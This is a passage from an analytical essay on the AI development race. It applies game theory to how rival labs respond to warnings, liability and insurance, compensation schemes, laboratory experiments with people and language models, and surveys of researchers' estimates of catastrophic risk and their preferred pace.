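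*Why AGI is not like climate change* explains why this evidence may not arrive by itself. Overfishing depletes the fish everyone is competing for, and climate damage accumulates visibly, so countries have growing reasons to cooperate. A lead in AI does not run out as fish stocks do, and a fault in an advanced system may stay hidden until it is too late. The essay concludes that evidence and persuasion have to change the game.

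Warnings can be hard to trust because they often come from competitors. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studies two rival AI labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to disclose its evidence to the other. If one lab discloses, the other may suspect it of exaggerating the danger to slow its rival down.

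One main result of the model is a "hysteresis trap", in which labs that fear losing their place in the race require too high a level of risk before they act, so even a compelling warning fails to produce joint action. The other is that a lab can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing selectively to make a warning look more severe. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it independently.

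The first result makes deadlock harder to identify, since a lab that ignores a strong warning may believe it and still be afraid to act alone. A simple calculation illustrates the second. Suppose that a test raises an alarm 60 per cent of the time if AI is dangerous and 10 per cent of the time if it is not. One alarm would raise a rival's estimate of the probability that AI is dangerous from 1 to 5.7 per cent, past the deadlock threshold. But if the rival knows that the lab ran five independent tests and would have reported any alarm while hiding the reassuring results, the same report raises its estimate to only 2.4 per cent, and the rival correctly reasons its way to staying in deadlock.

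Rivals can also react badly to a warning they accept. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but withheld from general release because it could find serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding notes that such an announcement alerts defenders to a danger but also shows competitors that somebody has built a powerful model, though public records cannot establish whether OpenAI changed its plans in response.

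In Ding's model, a lab with verified evidence of a danger decides whether to publish it, and its rival then decides whether to speed up. The evidence makes speeding up look more dangerous to the rival. But it also suggests that the first lab is ahead, because advanced projects produce such findings more often, and that makes catching up more valuable. Labs with the most valuable leads have the most to lose if a rival speeds up, so they withhold evidence more often.

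In Ding's numerical example, accident risk depends heavily on the reporting rules. When a lab's benefit from publishing is 4, the rival speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings, but the chance of an accident still falls slightly because defenders also act on the warnings. When larger rewards for reporting raise the benefit to 7, the rival speeds up after every warning, and the chance of an accident rises. If the lab in the first case can also warn defenders confidentially, the rival speeds up after only about 8 per cent of public warnings, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much.

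A rival that speeds up after a warning may still be more willing to sign an agreement, because it would also gain more from a joint halt. Suppose the warning convinces it that its chance of winning is 30 per cent, not 50. Its deadlock threshold then falls from 4.3 to about 1.7 per cent, so if it puts the risk at 3 per cent, it moves from deadlock into a prisoner's dilemma.

Much the same is true of a developer that thinks itself safer than its rivals. This belief gives it an extra reason to deploy first, which Tan calls a "saviour premium", equal to the cost of catastrophe multiplied by the difference in safety. Suppose catastrophe costs 20 and deployment costs 1. A developer that gives its own AI a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 80 per cent has a premium of 2, so it would deploy first even for no prize. If new evidence makes catastrophe look worse, the premium grows. Evidence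 that the developer's own methods are unsafe would reduce it, but a developer has little reason to accept that evidence from a competitor it distrusts.

Rivals could make warnings easier to believe by agreeing in advance on how to check them. A proposal in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, would have two states require their AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that reveal any tampering. A jointly run secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. Both states would decide beforehand what counted as a serious breach. This would bring rivals closer to verifying evidence for themselves, but a state in deadlock might refuse to join.

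*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubts that a limited disaster would lead to restraint, though some people expect one to provide evidence that nobody could dismiss. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that they had to hurry to build better defences. Tan also expects that such disasters would not deter racing, because the winner would still take most of the prize. But the harm from a catastrophe cancels out of a player's decision only if its rivals are already racing, so a disaster could still create support for an agreement to stop together.

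### Liability

Legal liability gives developers a private reason to care about harm to outsiders, and it can change how they rank the outcomes without their agreement. Suppose two developers each put the risk at 1 per cent, and whoever builds the AI has to pay for the danger it creates. Mutual racing is worth 3.1 to each before the bill, and each has an even chance of having to pay. If they expect a bill above 6.1, both would prefer mutual restraint, and the deadlock becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If they expect a bill above 9.0, racing alone is not worth it either.

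But developers calculate their expected damages from their own estimates of the risk. If the law imposes damages of 100 after a disaster, a developer that puts the risk at 1 per cent expects to pay only 1. The threat of damages therefore has the least effect on developers who are optimistic about the danger, who are also the most likely to be in deadlock because of that optimism.

Compulsory insurance would help with this. An insurer that estimated the risk at 7 per cent would charge at least 7 for the same cover, whatever the developer believed the risk to be. If a developer had to pay the premium when it deployed its AI, a charge of 7 would be enough to turn this deadlock into a prisoner's dilemma.

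The other difficulty is that a company can't pay damages if it is bankrupt or no longer exists. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes so large that compensation would not be feasible. He therefore proposes punitive damages that would make a company pay for the risk of catastrophe when it causes a smaller accident.

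Suppose a company's system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe worth $10 trillion and a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident for which a court could award damages. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million. To make the company bear that cost, a court would have to add $1 billion to the damages for the accident. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 per cent, the court would have to add $1 trillion, which very few companies could pay. The method therefore suits small risks of catastrophe better than risks of several per cent.

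Existing American law would need to change. Weil points out in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that victims have to prove negligence and that courts can award punitive damages only within tight limits. Weil would apply strict liability, which makes a defendant pay even if it took reasonable care. American law already applies strict liability to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, as Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?*. In a February 2026 talk, which Harvard's Berkman Klein Center lists as *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil added insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

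A reader of Weil's online summary objected that companies might work hard to prevent small accidents without doing much to prevent catastrophe. That would remove the warnings that small accidents provide while leaving most of the danger. Weil agreed that this was a problem and replied that the extra damages should depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated. A company would owe the most for the kinds of accidents it could prevent only by also making catastrophe less likely. Courts would have to estimate that correlation, and their estimates could easily be disputed.

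Other legal scholars give liability a smaller role. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see it mainly as a "gap-filler" until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024) replied, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, that liability directly addresses the central problem of frontier AI. Weil also reports that most objections to these proposals come from people who doubt either the risk of catastrophe or the politics. So the disagreement about danger remains, but the people who need persuading are legislators and judges rather than the heads of AI companies.

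Tan would collect the money in advance. A developer would deposit funds with an independent custodian, or issue a bond, and forfeit the money if it deployed an AI without a safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. Tan calculates that the deposit must be twice each player's loss from a catastrophe, which is 40 in the earlier example. Tan acknowledges that no company or state could post that much for a global disaster.

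The calculation assumes that the developer loses its deposit only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, which has a 10 per cent chance in the example. Under the rule Tan describes, a developer without a certificate would be certain to lose the money, so a deposit of 4 would deter it equally well. The smaller deposit makes the scheme much more affordable, but this version is closer to licensing than to liability because it works only if the certificate is reliable.

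### Paying the reluctant developer

A voluntary agreement can include a deadlocked developer if somebody compensates the developer enough. In a two-player race with the same scores, the optimist, at 1 per cent, loses about 3.1 from mutual restraint. A pessimistic rival at 20 per cent gains 14.8, so any payment between those figures leaves both better off. A moderate rival at 7 per cent gains only 2.6, which is too little to cover the optimist's loss.

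When all three race, the optimist has a smaller chance of winning and gives up only 1.1 by stopping. The moderate now gains 4.4 if the optimist stops, so either of the other two could compensate the optimist. Compensation may therefore be easier to arrange in a crowded race, although each party that gains would prefer that another pay.

The optimist may also be tempted to cheat after agreeing to a payment. If the pessimist paid the optimist 6 in the two-player race, the optimist would prefer that deal to mutual racing, but it could still get 9.0 by racing alone. Compensation of this size only turns the deadlock into a prisoner's dilemma, so enforcement is still needed to prevent racing. The optimist also needs assurance that the money will keep coming once it has fallen behind. And if developers can be paid for being reluctant to stop, others have a reason to exaggerate their optimism, or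 to join the race in order to be paid to leave it.

Tan considers sharing the prize instead, through a "windfall clause" that obliges the winner to pass on part of its gains. In the earlier example, the follower would need 40 per cent of the prize for Tan's players to stop deploying too soon. Sharing reduces the fear of coming second, which limits its effect on deadlock. If two developers agreed to divide their winnings equally, each would score 4 whoever won. At a 7 per cent risk, their dilemma would disappear without a penalty. At 1 per cent, each would still expect 3.1 if either built superintelligence and 0 if neither did, so both would want to go ahead.

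## Experiments with people and language models

The calculations so far assume that players compare their expected payoffs correctly and act on the result. Two studies from the summer of 2026 ran a small AI race, first with people and then with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Neither study was designed to examine deadlock, but their payoffs allow a rough comparison.

### The race

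In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished the experiment and 338 appear in the main analysis. Each person played a company racing against one other participant. The task is based on the model by Han and colleagues.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of experimental money, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

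Only a player who won or tied could then suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. A player in the 60 per cent group who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30 per cent risk.

### Which game each group was playing

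Fernández Domingos and Han note that the payoffs for a single round, 2.4, 2, 1 and 0.6, are those of a deadlock. The setback can change that over a whole race. An average race has nine rounds, so two players who always choose Safe can each expect 50 + 9 = 59 units. Two who always choose Unsafe can each expect 50 + 18 = 68 before the setback, which reduces that amount in proportion to the maximum risk. Both players do better by always choosing Safe than by always choosing Unsafe if the maximum risk is above 1 − 59/68, or about 13 per cent.

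The table gives the expected payoffs for players who make the same choice in every round. It includes a 30 per cent risk, which the experiment did not test.

| Maximum risk | Unilateral racing | Mutual restraint | Mutual racing | Unilateral restraint | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 30% (not tested) | 85.1 | 59 | 47.6 | 5.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
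| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

The 10 per cent group was therefore in a deadlock, and the other two were in social dilemmas, where both players would gain from mutual safety but may fail to achieve it. Fernández Domingos and Han did not set out to test this interpretation of the design.

On these payoffs, no group played a prisoner's dilemma, which would need a maximum risk between about 13 and 51 per cent. But a player could also choose Unsafe just once, which is enough to win a nine-round race by half a step against somebody who always chooses Safe. In the 60 per cent group, doing so carries a setback risk of under 7 per cent and raises the expected payoff from 59 to about 103. When Fernández Domingos and Han allowed for strategies that copy the opponent's last move, the only equilibria at 60 per cent had both players choosing Unsafe throughout, even though both would have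 done better if both had stayed Safe. The 60 per cent group is therefore the closest to a prisoner's dilemma.

The deadlock in the 10 per cent group was slight, because mutual racing paid only 2.2 units (about four pence) more than mutual restraint.

### How often people raced

From the second round onwards, participants chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group, 55.8 per cent in the 60 per cent group and 56.4 per cent in the 90 per cent group. The 10 per cent group, which faced the deadlock, raced somewhat more than the other two, but most choices were Unsafe in all three groups.

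Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, publishing them before they collected the data. They expected people to choose Safe more often at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but found no difference. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured with a choice between six gambles, to predict how often they raced, but these attitudes predicted almost nothing.

Those predictions did not cover the comparison that matters for deadlock, because Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent group later. The difference between that group and each of the others is barely statistically significant when each participant is treated as an independent observation (*p* = 0.049 after correcting for three comparisons). But partners influence each other, and the difference is no longer significant in regressions that allow for this and for participants' backgrounds. The groups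 also took part on different dates and drew on different populations. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group, 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group and 43 per cent of the 90 per cent group. The data are therefore compatible with either a modest effect of deadlock on racing or no effect.

If people race about as often in both kinds of game, an observer who sees them race learns little about which game they are in. Suppose the observer thinks a pair is equally likely to be in the 10 per cent group or the 60 per cent group, and then sees one player choose Unsafe. At the rates in the experiment, the probability that the pair is in the deadlock rises only from 50 to about 53 per cent.

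It would also follow that turning a deadlock into a dilemma does little by itself to slow a race. Raising the maximum risk from 10 to 60 per cent made mutual safety worth more than twice as much as mutual racing, but people chose Unsafe only about eight percentage points less often.

### Responding to the other player

After their main predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In one regression, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 2.4, which would raise a 45 per cent chance to 66 per cent.

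This result is less secure than it looks. The effect narrowly misses statistical significance in the regression that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, which allows for some pairs being more inclined to race than others. It is also less than half as large there as in the comparable version of their later analysis. They also warn that these associations do not show that one player's move caused the other's.

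The evidence about falling behind is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was significant only in the version of the analysis that accounted for each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were estimated to be somewhat more likely to choose it again. The phrase "falling behind" in the paper's title therefore describes only part of the data.

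Matching an opponent makes much less sense in a deadlock than in a stag hunt or a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If players in the 10 per cent group matched each other less than players in the other two groups did, that would be better evidence of deadlock than their overall rate of racing. The published regressions combine the three groups, so they do not show whether this happened.

### Language models in the same race

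*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared how seven language models and the human participants played the same race. Fernández Domingos and Han were among the co-authors. The study used 60 sequences of choices from each model. The models raced in self-play, and each received the rules, the maximum risk and the state of the race before every decision.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. Pham and colleagues also give rates at each level of risk for five of the models. The table compares these with the human rates from the second round onwards.

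| Maximum risk | People | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 57.7% | 12.3% | 83.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% | 70.8% | 80.1% | 72.3% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 56.7% | 14.5% | 62.6% | 69.9% | 53.9% |

The Gemini models raced most in the deadlock and less as the risk rose. Claude Opus 5 responded more sharply to risk, choosing Unsafe almost every time at low risk and almost never at high risk. Its overall rate of 33 per cent suggests that it seldom raced at 60 per cent risk either. An observer could usually have told which game Claude Opus 5 was in by whether it raced, but could not have done so for GPT-5-nano, which hardly raced at all.

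Even so, Claude Opus 5 may not have recognised a deadlock. A model that simply became more cautious as the risk rose would behave the same way. Comparing maximum risks of 10 and 20 per cent would be a better test, because the only change in the ranking of the four outcomes by payoff would be that mutual restraint moved above mutual racing.

Pham and colleagues were also cautious because a model can make a valid choice without understanding the race. They asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 685 questions. It answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules correctly but only 17 per cent of those about expected payoffs, which a player must calculate to tell a deadlock from a dilemma. They did not test the seven models in the main comparison this way, and some of those may well do better.

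The models' choices also depended heavily on their instructions. When Pham and colleagues described a company's executive as more or less willing to take risks, the rate of racing differed by 50 to 98 percentage points between the lowest and highest of six settings, depending on the model. A model's rate of racing without such a description is therefore weak evidence that it has a settled preference for speed over safety. Among people, the measured attitude to risk had almost no connection with racing.

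People's choices also varied more than GPT-5-nano's. A computer analysis sorted the sequences of choices into 11 common patterns. The human participants showed all 11, while three patterns covered 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's sequences. Some of the human variety may come from confusion or chance, but it suggests that people facing the same payoffs will not all race to the same extent.

### When a disaster harms both sides

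The setback in this race falls only on a player who wins or ties, so a player who comes second avoids it. Against an opponent who always races, a player who chooses Safe in the first round and Unsafe in the other eight finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 units. Racing from the start would bring a tie and, in the 90 per cent group, an expected payoff of 6.8 units. Some of the Unsafe choices in that group may therefore have come from players who had fallen behind and faced little risk of a setback. A company that lost the race to build superintelligence would not be protected in this way if the winner's system killed everyone.

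*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2017) describes an older experiment on climate change in which the danger was collective. Each member of a six-person group received €40, and the group had to raise €120. If it failed, each person had a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of losing whatever they had left. Contributing equally would leave everyone with €20. If nobody contributed, each person could expect to keep €36 at the lowest risk, €20 at the middle one and €4 at the highest.

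In money terms, the game is a deadlock at the lowest risk, because the players do better by failing together. At the highest risk, 90 per cent, cooperation would have left each member with five times as much as failure, but only about half of the groups reached the target. Most groups overall did not reach it, so groups facing the lower risks must have done so less often, which means people did respond to the stakes.

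Language models also seem to hold back more in games of chicken, where mutual racing is the worst outcome for both sides, than in prisoner's dilemmas. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios. Both players cooperated in 47 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas and 77 per cent of the games of chicken. This is evidence that the models respond to differences between games, but it does not compare a prisoner's dilemma with a deadlock.

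### A risk that nobody can dispute

In the AI race experiments, every player knew the maximum risk and the exact formula for a setback. The experimenters set the payoffs, so a participant who thought the risk was lower would have been mistaken. No pair of players could sincerely disagree about whether the race was safe or deadly, and the deadlock objection centres on that disagreement.

Players could still differ in how much they disliked risk. In the 10 per cent group, the most common choice in the test of risk attitudes was the safest option, which paid 28 units for certain. The next option offered an even chance of 24 or 36, which averages 30. Somebody that cautious would probably prefer a safe 59 units to a 90 per cent chance of 68, and so would not be in deadlock even in this group. Having many such people in the group would help explain why it behaved so much like the others.

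The stakes were also small. Participants received £2 for taking part and could earn at most £5 more, so their choices are poor evidence of what people would do with a company or a life at risk.

A vote before the race would test the objection more directly than the race itself. Each pair could vote on a rule requiring both players to choose Safe in every round. Compared with mutual racing, each player would gain 31.8 units under the rule in the 60 per cent group and lose 2.2 in the 10 per cent group. Removing the setback altogether would make the deadlock clearer, increasing the loss to 9 units. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend coordinated slowdowns as one extension, and such an experiment could show whether people who race at the same rate differ in whether they want to be stopped.

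## Surveys of estimated risk and preferred pace

The experimenters fixed the risk in the laboratory races, but real developers have to estimate it. The deadlock objection therefore depends on how likely developers think catastrophe is and whether they would want everyone to go slower. Most surveys on these questions cover AI researchers, not the heads of AI companies. People also differ in how much risk they will accept, so their risk estimates alone don't show whether they would prefer a slower pace.

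### Should the whole field slow down?

More than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, as Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. They might disagree about a particular agreement, since someone who would welcome a year's delay could still reject a ban. The figure also doesn't show whether they would want to slow down alone or only if everyone did.

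An older survey included a question more relevant to deadlock. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. As Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, AI Impacts asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. It told them to assume that "any change in speed affects all projects equally", so they didn't have to worry about falling behind a rival.

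| Preferred rate of progress | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

About 35 per cent wanted slower progress and 39 per cent wanted faster progress, so roughly two thirds did not choose a slowdown even with competition removed from the question. If developers' leaders had held the same range of views, some would have been in deadlock over slowing down.

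But the question was about humanity's future, and how a developer ranks the outcomes also depends on its own profits and status. A researcher who answered "somewhat slower" might still prefer, as a shareholder in an AI company, that everyone raced.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues report a larger survey, which they ran from University College London in June and July 2024. They emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers. Only 7.6 per cent started the survey, and the final analysis covers 4,260 people, 77 per cent of whom worked in universities or research organisations. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 40 per cent disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29 per cent agreed. Some of those who disagreed may have been content with the current pace, so the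 40 per cent probably overstates support for a slowdown. The 29 per cent are easier to interpret, because people who want AI as soon as possible have little reason to want an agreement to hold back.

The three surveys worded the question differently and reached different people, so the rise in support for slowing down, from 35 per cent in 2023 to more than half in 2026, does not measure a change of opinion. Support may still have grown over that period, as AI advanced a great deal.

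The evidence about staff at the leading companies is thinner. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. The signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's, according to a count that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. These percentages don't measure staff opinion, because some who didn't sign may have agreed with the statement or never seen it.

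A signature also doesn't show that the signatory wants to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". Someone with deadlock preferences about a slowdown today could sign sincerely because they expect the danger to grow and want a workable way to slow down by then.

Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said in September that many AI developers' staff "desperately want to slow down" and that more senior employees are generally more concerned, according to The Washington Times (2026). Marks knows these employees better than an outside pollster could, but as a safety researcher may hear most often from colleagues who share the concern.

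### How likely do researchers think catastrophe is?

In the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction, from AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The mean estimate was 9 per cent. The deadlock threshold is 4.3 per cent with the scores from the earlier examples, so the median estimate would be just above it.

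The same survey also shows that estimates of risk alone do not determine what pace researchers prefer. Grace and colleagues found that 58 per cent of researchers put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5 per cent or more, but only 35 per cent wanted slower progress. So at least 23 per cent of researchers saw a 5 per cent or greater chance of such outcomes and did not want slower progress.

These estimates depend on who answers and how the question is worded. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the AI Impacts survey came from an organisation focused on existential risk and treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They instead asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3 per cent named existential risk and 4 per cent named alignment or control, compared with 11 per cent who named malicious use. These results are compatible with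 a median estimate of 5 per cent, because someone can think extinction is possible and still worry more about a more likely harm.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that AI Impacts had left out conferences on AI and ethics. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is some reassurance about who replied but doesn't address who was invited. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) provides an extreme example of selection. Before a Harvard event, the audience gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent, while AI researchers had given 16.2 per cent in answer to a similar question.

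A single estimate of the danger also omits how much a slower pace would reduce it, which determines what a developer could gain from restraint. The best recent evidence on that comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists who answer regular surveys. In May and June 2026 they estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. The median answers appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*:

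| Catastrophe by | If AI progresses slowly until 2030 | If AI progresses rapidly until 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Suppose a developer accepts these figures, has the scores from the earlier examples and sees no benefit in slow progress except lower risk. If it counts only the danger up to 2030, mutual racing is worth about 3.1 to it and mutual restraint −0.1. If it counts the danger up to 2050, the values are −0.7 and −0.9, so it still prefers mutual racing. If it counts the danger up to 2100, they are −5.4 and −1.8, so it prefers mutual restraint. The developer is therefore in deadlock unless it cares about what happens after 2050.

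The comparison is rough because the two scenarios describe how capable AI becomes, not what pace anybody chooses. AI might progress slowly because the research is hard, and an agreement to slow down might not reduce the danger as much as that would. The definition of catastrophe also excludes an AI taking control without killing many people.

A precise percentage can also hide ignorance. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* uses the example of a die with a star on one side and three sides nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six but could be as high as four in six. Similarly, a developer might have solid evidence for only a 1 per cent risk but be unable to rule out 20 per cent. If it reported 1 per cent, it would appear to be in deadlock, even though the range from 1 to 20 per cent includes all three games.

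### Does the disagreement yield to evidence?

If developers disagree only because some have missed important arguments, discussion should bring them closer together. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this with an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people sceptical of the danger from AI and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were all experts, recruited with help from the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism community.

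Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. All participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovered.

| Median estimate | At the start | At the end |
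|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The groups hardly converged, and not all of the change came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the greater attention AI risk had received since the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. Misunderstanding probably did not prevent agreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

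The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements stemmed from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the fate of less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

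The gap was much smaller over a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a median 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. Part of the dispute is therefore about timing, since somebody who expects the danger centuries from now may see no reason to slow down this decade.

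Participants also searched for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was about tests of whether AI could act dangerously on its own, run by the AI evaluation organisation METR (then called ARC Evals). The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

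The institute gives an example of an informative crux in which bad news would raise a sceptic's estimate from 1 to 3.4 per cent, and good news would lower a concerned participant's from 25 to 6.2 per cent. Neither estimate would cross a deadlock threshold of 4.3 per cent.

The expert panel is a larger and more recent test of whether people change their minds. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters predicted how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

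Meanwhile, AI was improving faster than many respondents expected. They had predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert three to four hours, succeeding 80 per cent of the time. In May, before the survey closed, METR measured one model at just over three hours. But the scale measures AI's importance, and someone can come to think AI is more important without thinking it is more dangerous.

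Ordinary researchers might respond more to new information than these participants did. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, despite strong technical skills, had limited exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. In the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, however, 55 per cent of respondents said people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

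Checking old predictions could eventually show whose judgment to trust. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to examine whether people who predict well five to eight years ahead hold different views on long-term existential risks. That analysis depends on questions that resolve in 2030, which may be too late to influence a race already under way.

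### Facts and values

Evidence can change estimates of risk without settling how much risk people should accept. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that many risk-management frameworks treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, but no forecast could show that the limit should be 1 per cent instead.

One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration described a 1 per cent risk as high. Another thought that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying was 1 per cent or 25 per cent. A developer with similar views could have a deadlock threshold below 1 per cent and might favour restraint even if it thought the danger was low.

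Some of the researchers that O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed may both worry about existential risk and want AI developed quickly. Those who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than those who did not to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 per cent against 1 per cent). They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The worried respondents may not be the ones who wanted speed, but believing that powerful AI is coming evidently does not make researchers as a group want to delay it. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, in which 41 per cent saw both high risks and high benefits. Whether these scientists want to slow down depends on how they weigh the two.

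A better survey would separate disagreement about the risks from disagreement about which pace to choose given those risks. It could ask researchers to estimate the risk at the current pace and at a slower one, and then ask which pace they would choose if those risks were, say, 5 and 2 per cent. If people whose estimates differed widely chose the same pace given these figures, their dispute would be mainly about facts. If they still chose differently, better evidence about the risks would not be enough to make them agree on a pace.

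### The people who decide

Executives and officials decide how fast the leading developers go, and they may not share researchers' views. Even among researchers, O'Donovan and colleagues found that those in companies were more likely than those in universities to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Executives also know about unreleased models, often own large stakes in their companies, and chose to lead an AI company. People who thought the danger unacceptable would have been less likely to do so, although Marks's remark about senior employees suggests that the people near the top are not simply the least worried.

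Roussel and colleagues partly base the 15 per cent risk in their model of two competing states on the AI Impacts survey. They also treat expert statements, government actions and opinion polls as signs that people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They think this growing fear makes a moratorium more likely to suit both states. But a government acts on its own estimate of the risk, and the officials who form that estimate may have heard mostly from companies or the armed forces. Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, but the public is not a player in the model.

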